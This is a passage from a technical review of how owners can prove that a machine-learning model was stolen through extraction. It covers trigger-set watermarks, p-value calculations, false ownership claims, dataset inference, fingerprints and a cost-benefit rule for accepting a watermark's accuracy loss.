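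The error matters less than it might, because unmarked models score only 6.67% on the two-label measure for that task and even the worst copy scores nearly ten times as high. On the same measure, EWE copies fell to 22.34% after removal and MEA-Defender copies to 15.52%. Nine other removal methods left between 72.67% and 96.67% of the class-feature mark in CIFAR-10 copies, so that mark is the most durable watermark in the comparison.

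WRK is an easier test for the class-feature watermark, though, because it exploits the way EWE and MEA-Defender make triggers by altering ordinary task images. A class-feature watermark contains no altered images, so the attack has much less to exploit. The same team designed both the attack and the watermark that withstands it, and Lukas and colleagues found that schemes tend to break under attacks adapted to them. An attack that targets a tight cluster of unrelated images would be a fairer test.

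Mei and colleagues report that their T2S watermark survives extraction and later attempts at removal. The threats they considered included pruning, quantization (storing the parameters with less precision) and a second round of extraction. Their paper appeared in June 2026, four months after Luan and colleagues presented SSLExtraction. Luan and colleagues tested neither T2S nor the class-feature watermark, so the two schemes with the best published survival rates have not been tested against the method that did the most damage to the others.

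## When does a match on the trigger set prove that a model was copied?

An owner who tests a suspect model gets a count of matches, such as 19 on 100 triggers. The count is evidence of copying only if a benign model would rarely reach it. The owner therefore runs a hypothesis test. They assume that the suspect is benign, calculate the probability that a benign model would match at least that many triggers, and accuse only if that probability is below a limit set in advance.

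Write $b$ for the benign match rate, which is the probability that a benign model gives the owner's answer to a trigger. If the answers to different triggers are independent, the chance of at least $k$ matches on $n$ triggers is

$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,b^i(1-b)^{n-i}$$

This chance is the p-value. The owner knows $n$ and $k$ exactly but has to estimate $b$, and the verdict often depends on that estimate.

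### How many triggers the owner needs

Jia and colleagues used a t-test at 95% confidence for EWE. They set $b$ to random guessing, which is 10% with ten classes, and called this a cautious upper limit because their unmarked models often matched at much lower rates. On that assumption, 30 queries are enough if the copy's watermark success rate is above 23%. Their weakest copy, at 18.74%, needs just under 100 queries. They don't trust the t-test with fewer than 30 queries, so higher success rates don't reduce the number further.

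The binomial formula gives a similar answer. With 30 triggers and $b$ at 10%, six matches have a p-value of 0.073 and seven have 0.026, so the owner needs seven matches, or 23%, to get below 0.05. With 100 triggers, the owner needs 16.

A copy whose true match rate only equals these figures will often escape detection. For example, a copy that matches each trigger with probability 23% reaches seven matches out of 30 only about 55% of the time, so the owner would miss nearly half of such copies. The 95% level is also lenient for an accusation of theft, because an owner who tested 20 honest rivals should expect up to one false alarm. To bring the risk of a false alarm below one in a thousand for each honest rival, an owner with 100 triggers and $b$ at 10% needs 21 matches.

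### Why the benign match rate decides the verdict

A high match rate on MAT's triggers can be misleading, because benign models often confuse the same images. On CIFAR-10, benign models matched 45.40% of the triggers, and the watermark-avoiding copy that Luan and colleagues made matched 44.49%. With 100 triggers, a benign model would reach 44 or more matches about 65% of the time, so the copy's match rate is not evidence of copying.

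Evidence of copying can look overwhelming when it is tested against the wrong alternative. Luan and colleagues tested whether a copied model's answers were statistically independent of the watermarked model's and got a p-value of about $10^{-18}$. This shows that the two models' answers were related, but it doesn't prove copying, because any two competent classifiers trained on the same task give related answers.

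Li and colleagues compare the suspect model with a benign one, so a high match rate alone doesn't count as proof of copying. In their CIFAR-10 results, a hard-label copy of a model watermarked with MAT, without its extra loss term, matched 37% of the trigger set, with a p-value of about 0.1. The copy under the margin scheme matched only 10%, but its p-value was about 0.001 because benign models almost never match that scheme's random labels.

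Their p-values also allow a rough estimate of MAT's benign match rate. If the test compared 100 answers from each model, a benign rate of about 30% reproduces both the $10^{-11}$ for their soft-label copy, which had a 74% match rate, and the $10^{-4}$ for their hard-label copy, which had 56%. The later study's benign rate is much higher, at 45.40%, and with that rate the hard-label copy's p-value would rise to about 0.02.

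Laboratories also report different benign rates for other schemes. The next table gives the rates that two groups measured on CIFAR-10. The last column uses the binomial formula to calculate how many of 100 triggers a suspect model must match for there to be less than a one in a thousand chance that a model that wasn't copied would match at least as many.

| Scheme | Measured by | Benign match rate | Matches needed out of 100 |
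|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | Luan and colleagues | 0.52% | 5 |
| EWE | Xiao and colleagues | 17.53% | 31 |
| Margin | Luan and colleagues | 0.64% | 5 |
| Margin | Xiao and colleagues | 10.00% | 21 |
| MEA-Defender | Luan and colleagues | 1.40% | 7 |
| MEA-Defender | Xiao and colleagues | 0.96% | 6 |
| MAT | Luan and colleagues | 45.40% | 62 |

The 10% for the margin scheme comes from a test with only ten triggers. The 17.53% for EWE matters more because it is above the rate expected from random guessing, so that rate is not a safe upper limit for $b$. Nineteen matches on 100 EWE triggers have a p-value of 0.005 if $b$ is 10%, and 0.39 if it is 17.53%. An owner should therefore measure the benign rate on the actual trigger set, using several models like those an honest competitor would build.

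### Five matches in a hundred

The margin scheme gives a closer case. The watermark-avoiding copy matched 5.39% of its triggers, or about five in 100, while benign models averaged 0.64%. Subtracting the chances of zero to four matches from 1 gives

$$1-(0.5262+0.3389+0.1081+0.0227+0.0036)=0.0005$$

A model that was not copied and matches at the average rate would get five or more matches about once in 2,000 tests. By this calculation, the matches are still fairly strong evidence of theft, even though the copy was supposed to have lost its watermark.

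But the average comes from five benign models of different designs, with a reported standard deviation of 1.52 percentage points. An honest model one standard deviation above the average would match 2.16% of the triggers. The same calculation then gives

$$1-(0.1126+0.2486+0.2717+0.1960+0.1049)=0.066$$

or about 0.07, which would not pass even at the lenient 95% level. A change of a point and a half in the benign rate makes the p-value more than a hundred times larger.

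The reported spread cannot be quite right either, because five rates that average 0.64% and can't fall below zero have a standard deviation of at most 1.43 points. It reaches that maximum when one model matches 3.2% and the other four match nothing. Five matches would have a p-value of about 0.22 against the model that matches 3.2%, so the average can obscure which honest competitor is most at risk of a false accusation.

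More triggers would help determine whether the model was copied. If both rates stayed the same with 500 triggers, the copy would match 27 of them, and the p-value at 2.16% would fall to about 0.00002. Training more benign models would also help, and it would not lower the source model's clean accuracy as adding triggers would.

### The 30% convention

Luan and colleagues follow a convention, which they trace to the MEA-Defender paper, that an attacker has removed a watermark once its success rate is 30% or lower. This threshold ignores the benign match rate, so it is not a statistical test. For the margin scheme, the rule would count 30 matches out of 100 as removal, although that many matches would be overwhelming evidence of copying. Even at a benign rate of 2.16%, a benign model would get that many with a probability of about $10^{-25}$. For MAT, the average benign model's match rate is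 well above 30%, so the rule would count that model as carrying the watermark.

One ordinary copy of an MEA-Defender model matched 27.50% of the triggers, compared with 1.40% for benign models. Under the 30% rule, the watermark counts as removed, but a match rate that high on 100 triggers would give the owner very strong evidence of copying.

### A ratio of two p-values

Luan and colleagues recognise that a match rate means little without a benign comparison, and they propose a measure that needs no fixed threshold. They run a chi-square test, which checks whether two sets of answers are related, between the suspect and the watermarked model. A second test compares the suspect with a benign model. Their measure is

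$$r=\frac{p_w}{p_b}$$

where $p_w$ comes from the first test and $p_b$ from the second. A smaller p-value means a clearer relationship, so a small $r$ suggests that the suspect is closer to the watermarked model, and a large $r$ suggests that it is closer to the benign one.

This works for the MAT copy at 44.49%, which gets a huge $r$ and so counts as benign. But a copy can match far more triggers than a benign model would and still get a huge $r$. One extracted copy of an EWE model matched 18.93% of its triggers, against 0.52% for benign models, and its $r$ was $10^{52}$. It answered the other 81% as a benign model would, and those answers outweighed the matches.

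Their main table also contains two ratios that don't match the p-values beside them. For one MAT copy, $p_w$ is $10^{-54}$ and $p_b$ is $10^{-102}$, so $p_w/p_b$ is $10^{48}$, but the table prints $10^{-48}$. The exponent for one EWE copy also has the wrong sign, which reverses the verdict. With both errors corrected, nine of the 20 copies made with ordinary extraction methods are closer to the benign model by this ratio, although all 20 were stolen.

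A court also could not get a false accusation rate from $r$, because nobody has worked out how often a model that was not copied would have an $r$ below a given value. Computing $r$ requires a benign model too. For EWE and MAT, the owner can use the version saved before adding the watermark, but for the margin scheme and MEA-Defender, the owner has to train one specially.

### When the accuser cheats

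All these calculations assume that the owner chose the triggers honestly. A dishonest accuser could query a rival's model first, collect 100 of its mistakes and present them as a trigger set. The rival's model would match all 100, and the binomial formula would give a tiny p-value because it does not account for the accuser choosing the triggers after seeing the answers.

The standard reply is a timestamped commitment, in which the owner computes a short code from the model, the triggers and their labels and posts it on a public, dated record. The code doesn't reveal the triggers, but it won't match if the owner later swaps in different ones. According to *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a judge should then check that the accuser's model and the suspect model both match enough of the triggers, that the commitment is valid, and that it predates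 any commitment for the suspect model.

The researchers reviewed watermarks and similar schemes and found that most papers other than DAWN's did not explicitly require a timestamp. They knew of no existing model that had one. Xiao and colleagues' more recent scheme assumes that the owner stores the watermark samples on a trusted platform with a date.

Timestamps stop an accuser from building a trigger set out of mistakes a rival's model is already known to make, but Liu and colleagues showed that false claims are still possible. Adversarial examples that fool one network often fool others trained for the same task. The accuser can therefore prepare images that most future models will misclassify in a chosen way, timestamp them, and wait for a competitor to release a model.

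In the experiments, the accuser trained a model and several independent helper models: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and two for a face dataset. The accuser then adjusted 100 images, by up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, until all these models gave the false label. The suspect models had different designs and separate training data, and the accuser had no access to them while preparing the images.

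A judge also needs a threshold for the match rate. Liu and colleagues tried one that averages the match rates of honest models and copies, and a usually stricter one based only on copies. For the table, the accuser had to get every image classified as a specified wrong label, as EWE and DAWN require.

| Suspect model | False match rate | EWE thresholds (average, copies only) | DAWN thresholds (average, copies only) |
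|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 32.9%, 64.0% | 38.5%, 76.0% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 87.6% | 37.5%, 63.0% | 42.5%, 82.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition (faces) | 68.0% | 2.9%, 2.0% | 26.0%, 45.0% |

Amazon Rekognition is a commercial service that detects features of faces, and the accuser knew neither its design nor its training data. The false claim exceeded every threshold in the table except DAWN's copies-only threshold on CIFAR-10. According to the paper's text, only one scheme, a different one, resisted under the copies-only threshold, which slightly overstates the result. EWE's thresholds for faces are low because the watermark had not transferred to the copies, which matched only 2.0% of the triggers, while the best-matching honest model matched 3.7%.

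The attack takes little compute. On one graphics card, preparing the CIFAR-10 images took about 14 minutes, and training each helper took 18 minutes. The accuser doesn't need a good model either. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model was 75.0% accurate could still beat the averaged thresholds against a suspect that was 86.3% accurate. The accuser does need data like the suspect's, so the attack may not work against models trained on rare or private data, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

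Frontier stitching is even easier to abuse because its trigger inputs have correct labels. An accuser can commit to ordinary images with their true labels, and every competent model will match them, whether or not it was copied.

*FIT-Print* (2025) demonstrates a similar attack on three fingerprinting methods, which add no watermark. The accuser registers a fingerprint that transfers between models, then claims ownership of an independent model that was registered later. After the attack, independent models were about as close to the accuser's model as reused ones, or closer.

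### Checking the accuser's triggers

A judge can detect triggers that fool every model, because they also fool models the judge knows were trained independently. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several such models and reject the claim if those models also match the triggers. This measures the benign match rate again, but on models that the accuser did not choose.

This check depends on the timestamp. Without one, the accuser can query the suspect model and build triggers that work on it but fail on other models. Testing those triggers on the judge's models would then seem to support the claim. An accuser who files many claims might learn enough about the judge's models to build triggers that fail on them, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for each one.

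The judge could instead choose the trigger set. The owner would then need the judge's help with every model before releasing it, including the many that never end up in a dispute. Having the judge choose doesn't work for DAWN, because its triggers come from customers' queries.

Honest companies could also protect themselves from false ownership claims by training their models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5% when the accuser could choose the easiest wrong labels. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, about as much as some watermarks do, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.

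### Use in a legal dispute

Liu and colleagues describe no lawsuit or public dispute in which somebody relied on a trigger-set match. Their judge is hypothetical, and they staged the false claims themselves. Their work therefore leaves open how a real court would treat a p-value of 0.0005 that depends on five benign models.

The judge can test the suspect model through its public API without telling the company that runs it. Once the owner reveals the triggers in a hearing, however, the other side can train its model to answer them correctly, so the owner should test before making the accusation and keep some triggers in reserve.

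A sound match shows that the source model's answers probably influenced the suspect model's training, but it doesn't show who collected them. A company might have bought its labels from a contractor who secretly queried the source model, and the trigger set would match just as well.

DAWN comes closest to proving that a model was copied, since it gives each account its own false answers. However, an accuser could invent queries and claim that a customer sent them. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues suggest that customers sign their queries, perhaps with one periodic signature for each batch to reduce overhead. An accuser working with a dishonest customer could still submit doctored images, so Liu and colleagues add that the judge might have to punish the customer who signed them.

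## Can an owner get comparable proof without giving up accuracy?

Some ownership tests don't change the model, so it loses no accuracy, and an owner can use them even if the model is already on sale. They check for traits that a copy inherits anyway, such as traces of the owner's training data or the source model's particular mistakes. However, the evidence is usually weaker than a good watermark's, and the tests can wrongly identify a rival's independently built model as a copy.

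### Dataset inference

Training moves a model's decision boundaries away from the examples it learns from. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, argue that a copy picks up some of this pattern from the source model's answers. The owner's training images should then lie unusually far from the copy's boundaries too. The test has four steps:

1. Take private training images and unseen public images of the same kind, and measure how far each lies from the source model's boundaries. The owner adds noise in a random direction, step by step, until the answer changes, and records the distance. Ten tries with each of three kinds of noise give 30 distances per image.
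2. Train a small network on these distances to tell private images from public ones.
3. Measure the same distances on the suspect model, for equal numbers of private and public images, and feed them to the small network.
4. Compare the two sets of scores with a t-test. If the private images look significantly more like training data, claim the model. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

The test needs only hard labels from the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, with ten private images, the p-value was about $10^{-42}$ for the source model itself, $10^{-4}$ for copies trained on its soft or hard labels, and 0.675 for an independent model. On CIFAR-100, the p-value for the same kinds of copies was about 0.1, so ten images were too few. Maini and colleagues needed fewer than 50 images to reach the 1% significance level in most of the thefts they tried. Testing 100 images takes up to 30,000 queries.

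The test depends on averaging over many examples, as a linear model shows. Suppose each input has $D$ coordinates of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the model trains once on $m$ examples. Each training example adds its own noise to the weights, so it scores $D\sigma^2$ higher on average than a new example. The other examples make the score vary by about $\sigma^2\sqrt{mD}$. With $m = 50{,}000$ and $D = 900$, the difference is $900\sigma^2$ and the variation is about $6{,}700\sigma^2$, so one score is almost no evidence of whether the example was used in training. Averaging over the whole training set cuts the variation to about $30\sigma^2$, far below the $900\sigma^2$ difference.

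An owner will not want to hand over the whole private training set, though. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, calculate how often the linear test would accuse an honest model if the owner revealed only $k$ images:

$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the numbers above and $k = 10$, the answer is 44%.

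### Honest rivals with similar data

Real networks memorise more than this linear model does, which is why ten images can be enough to identify a copy. Ten images can also lead the owner to mistake an independently trained model for a copy. In the original experiments, the independent model had trained on the same public images that the owner used for comparison. Szyller and colleagues tested a more realistic rival by splitting the CIFAR-10 training images between the owner and the rival and training a model on each half. Both models were 87% accurate.

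Dataset inference falsely flagged the rival with a p-value of about $10^{-8}$, and about $10^{-2}$ on CIFAR-100. Revealing more private images strengthened the false result. Szyller and colleagues then added some data like the rival's to the small network's training, and also tried a larger network, but the p-values were still $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-7}$, respectively.

In *MOVE*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found the same problem with two different network designs, each trained on its own half of CIFAR-10. The test identified each model as a copy of the other, with p-values of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$. Both groups attribute this to the similarity of the data, since models trained on similar images learn similar boundaries. Two companies could easily face this problem if they bought data from the same vendor or worked in the same narrow field.

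A thief can also escape the test by training the copy to resist adversarial examples, which evens out the distances to the boundary. Szyller and colleagues tried this with a thief who had stolen the owner's whole dataset. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, so the owner could not prove theft. The copy's accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100, a large loss for a commercial product.

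### A test for distilled language models

The most recent attempt to control false accusations is a small study of language models, Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*. Their auditor has logs of the questions that the suspect's maker sent to the source model. The auditor fine-tunes 50 practice models on the source model's written reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions, then measures how well each model predicts the source model's reasoning, word by word.

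For every question, the auditor fits one bell curve to the scores of the distilled models and another to those of the independent models. Suppose the curves centre on −0.8 and −1.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the suspect scores −0.9. The logarithm of the ratio of the distilled curve to the independent curve at −0.9 is $(0.3^2-0.1^2)/(2\times 0.2^2) = 1$, which slightly favours distillation. The auditor sums these values over 500 questions and ranks the total against those of the independent practice models.

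Single questions barely separated distilled suspects from independent ones, but the totals separated them perfectly, and the test classified every suspect correctly. It still flagged suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning, although their totals were closer to those of honest models.

With 50 independent practice models, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching a p-value of 0.001 would take 999 practice models, which would be very expensive for a large model. The honest suspects also learned from short reference answers, so a rival who had legitimately trained on some other model's reasoning would probably be harder to clear. Chen and Du add that the method assumes the suspect followed the same training procedure as the practice models.

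### Fingerprints that copies share

A fingerprint is a set of inputs on which a source model and its copies give the same unusual answers. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, build theirs from adversarial examples that fool the source model and its copies but not benign models. They call these examples conferrable, and the owner finds them as follows:

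1. Train 18 practice copies on the source model's labels and 18 benign models on the true labels.
2. Start from an ordinary image and search for a small change that makes the copies agree on a wrong label while the benign models avoid it.
3. Multiply the share of copies that give the wrong label by the share of benign models that don't. Keep the image if the result is at least 0.95.
4. Send the kept images to the suspect, and call it a copy if its answers match the source model's often enough.

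The filter in step 3 passes only images that work on all 36 models, because with 18 models of each kind, a single failure lowers the score to $17/18 = 0.944$.

The fingerprints work less well on new models. When the change to each pixel was at most 0.01, new copies gave the fingerprint's answer 85% of the time and new benign models 42%. At 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. Many of the wrong labels come from mixing up similar classes, such as cat and dog, which any classifier might do. Models trained on the same data also share weaknesses.

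A fingerprint can still identify copies when benign models match it 42% of the time, because copies match much more often. The threshold for the smallest changes was 63%. If the answers were independent, a benign model with a 42% match rate would reach 63 matches out of 100 about once in 50,000 tests. The weak point of this estimate is the 42% rate, which may be higher for a rival with similar data or a similar network. In a test with ten new copies and ten new benign models, the fingerprint separated the two groups perfectly, while an older fingerprint did only slightly better than chance.

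The fingerprint survived several extraction attacks, including ones that used only hard labels or a different network design. Adversarial training of the copy removed it, reducing the match rate to 15% while the copy reached 89.75% accuracy, slightly better than the source model's 89.30%. A thief could also remove it without losing accuracy by taking a network trained on other images and training it further on CIFAR-10 images labeled by the source model.

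Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, found that a much simpler fingerprint does about as well as the best published ones on two standard benchmarks. The owner collects ordinary images that the source model gets wrong and checks whether the suspect makes the same mistakes. Let $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ be the accuracy of the source model and the suspect, and $\delta$ the share of ordinary images on which they disagree. For one such image, a different model escapes a false match with probability at least

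$$\frac{\delta-(1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}$$

If the source model is 90% accurate, the suspect is 92% accurate and they disagree on 15% of images, the bound is $(0.15-0.08)/0.10$, or 70%, so a benign model would match at most 30% of the time. To compute the bound, the owner has to measure the disagreement rate for each suspect.

Godinot and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy and point out that fingerprints generally carry no guarantee on false alarms. Trigger sets with random labels have an advantage on false alarms because benign models rarely match them. *LiteGuard* (2026), which proposes a fingerprint that needs less computation, treats a match as preliminary evidence for screening suspects.

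For language models, "fingerprint" also covers schemes that plant a secret response through light extra training, as Zhao and colleagues note in their survey. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated ten recent fingerprint schemes with attacks a dishonest host could carry out, while keeping the models useful.

### Restyling some of the training images

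Embedded external features are a middle case, because they change the training data but keep every label correct. In Li and colleagues' MOVE, the owner redraws 10% of the training images in the style of an oil painting and trains the source model on the mixture. The owner also trains an ordinary model on the original images, then trains a small classifier to tell the two models apart. With API access, the classifier's input is the change in a model's probabilities between an original image and its restyled version. A t-test then checks whether the suspect model's response is closer to the source model's than the ordinary model's response is.

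On CIFAR-10, the restyled model was 91.99% accurate and the ordinary one 91.79%, a difference that is probably noise. On 20 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 82.40% to 80.40%. Restyling more images can strengthen the signal but may cost more accuracy.

In the API tests on CIFAR-10, the p-value was about $10^{-6}$ for a soft-label copy, $10^{-3}$ for a hard-label copy and 0.98 for an independent model. As with CosWM, a thief could block the test by returning only labels. An independent model trained partly on paintings might also look more like a copy.

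### Side by side with watermarks

Kim and colleagues compared their margin scheme with dataset inference and embedded external features on CIFAR-10. The last three columns group the copies by how the thief trained them.

| Method | Source model's accuracy | p-value, source model | Soft labels | Hard labels | Soft and true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 92.03% | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
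| Embedded external features | 91.86% | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| Margin watermark | 87.81% | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-8}$ |

The margin scheme gave much stronger evidence but lowered accuracy by about four points. The size of the gap in evidence depends on the set-up, since Maini and colleagues got a p-value of $10^{-4}$ for similar copies and an owner can test more images. False accusations are a more serious problem. Szyller and colleagues' honest rival had a p-value of $10^{-8}$, far more incriminating than the $10^{-2}$ that Kim and colleagues measured for real copies, so no single threshold would flag those copies without also flagging the rival.

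In Charette and colleagues' ranking test, the watermarks CosWM and DAWN also ranked the copies much better than fingerprints did, even when the thief had copied a single model. The fingerprints may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers allowed changes of up to 0.095 per pixel, and larger changes make benign models match more often.

### A break-even rule

An owner can compare the two approaches by putting a value on each side. A watermark is worth its accuracy cost when

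$$q\,(d_w-d_f)\,V > a\,v$$

$q$ is the chance that somebody steals the model and sells the copy. The chance of proving that theft is $d_w$ with the watermark and $d_f$ with the best method that doesn't reduce accuracy. $V$ is the value the owner recovers with proof, $a$ is the accuracy lost to the watermark, in percentage points, and $v$ is the value to the owner of one percentage point of accuracy.

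Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of theft is 10% and that proof would recover \$2 million. The watermark would prove the theft 80% of the time, and a method that doesn't reduce accuracy would prove it 30% of the time. The watermark's extra expected recovery is $0.10 \times 0.50 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 100{,}000$ dollars, which equals the value of one point of accuracy if that point is worth \$100,000 over the product's life.

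An accuracy loss of 0.3 points, about what Xiao and colleagues measured for class-feature watermarks on CIFAR-10, would cost the owner \$30,000, so the watermark is worth using. A loss of 5 points, close to Kim and colleagues' figure for the margin scheme, would cost \$500,000, which is too much. The break-even loss is exactly one point. DAWN, which loses half a point or less, would also be worth using if it offered the same gain in proof.

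The next table keeps the same values for proof and accuracy and shows how likely theft must be before the watermark pays.

| Gain in the chance of proof | 0.3-point cost | 5-point cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90 points | 1.7% | 28% |
| 50 points | 3% | 50% |
| 20 points | 7.5% | Never pays |
| 5 points | 30% | Never pays |

The cost of lost accuracy matters most in this example. Better proof can't justify the watermark that lowers accuracy by 5 points, because at a 10% chance of theft, even perfect proof would be worth only \$200,000 more than a free method that proved nothing. The owner is also certain to bear the accuracy cost but benefits only if a theft happens. That cost depends on the business as much as on the scheme. If customers hardly notice errors and a point is worth \$10,000, the 5-point watermark costs \$50,000 and is worth using.

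The chance of theft is usually the factor the owner knows least about. An owner can measure the accuracy loss before release by training a model with and without the watermark, but nobody can measure in advance how many customers will steal the model.

How much proof a watermark adds depends on the owner's data and the thief's extraction method. A hospital network with scans that nobody else has could rely on dataset inference more safely, so a watermark would add less. Where competitors train on similar data, dataset inference proves little and a watermark adds more. It adds less if the thief uses an extraction method designed to avoid the watermark, like Luan and colleagues'. Since dataset inference and fingerprints don't change the model, an owner can also use them on a watermarked model, and $d_w$ should then count the combined evidence.

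The rule leaves out two effects. A watermark that thieves know about may deter some of them, which adds to its value. A false accusation could bring legal costs and damage the owner's reputation, which counts against any method with a high or unknown benign match rate, including methods that don't reduce accuracy.
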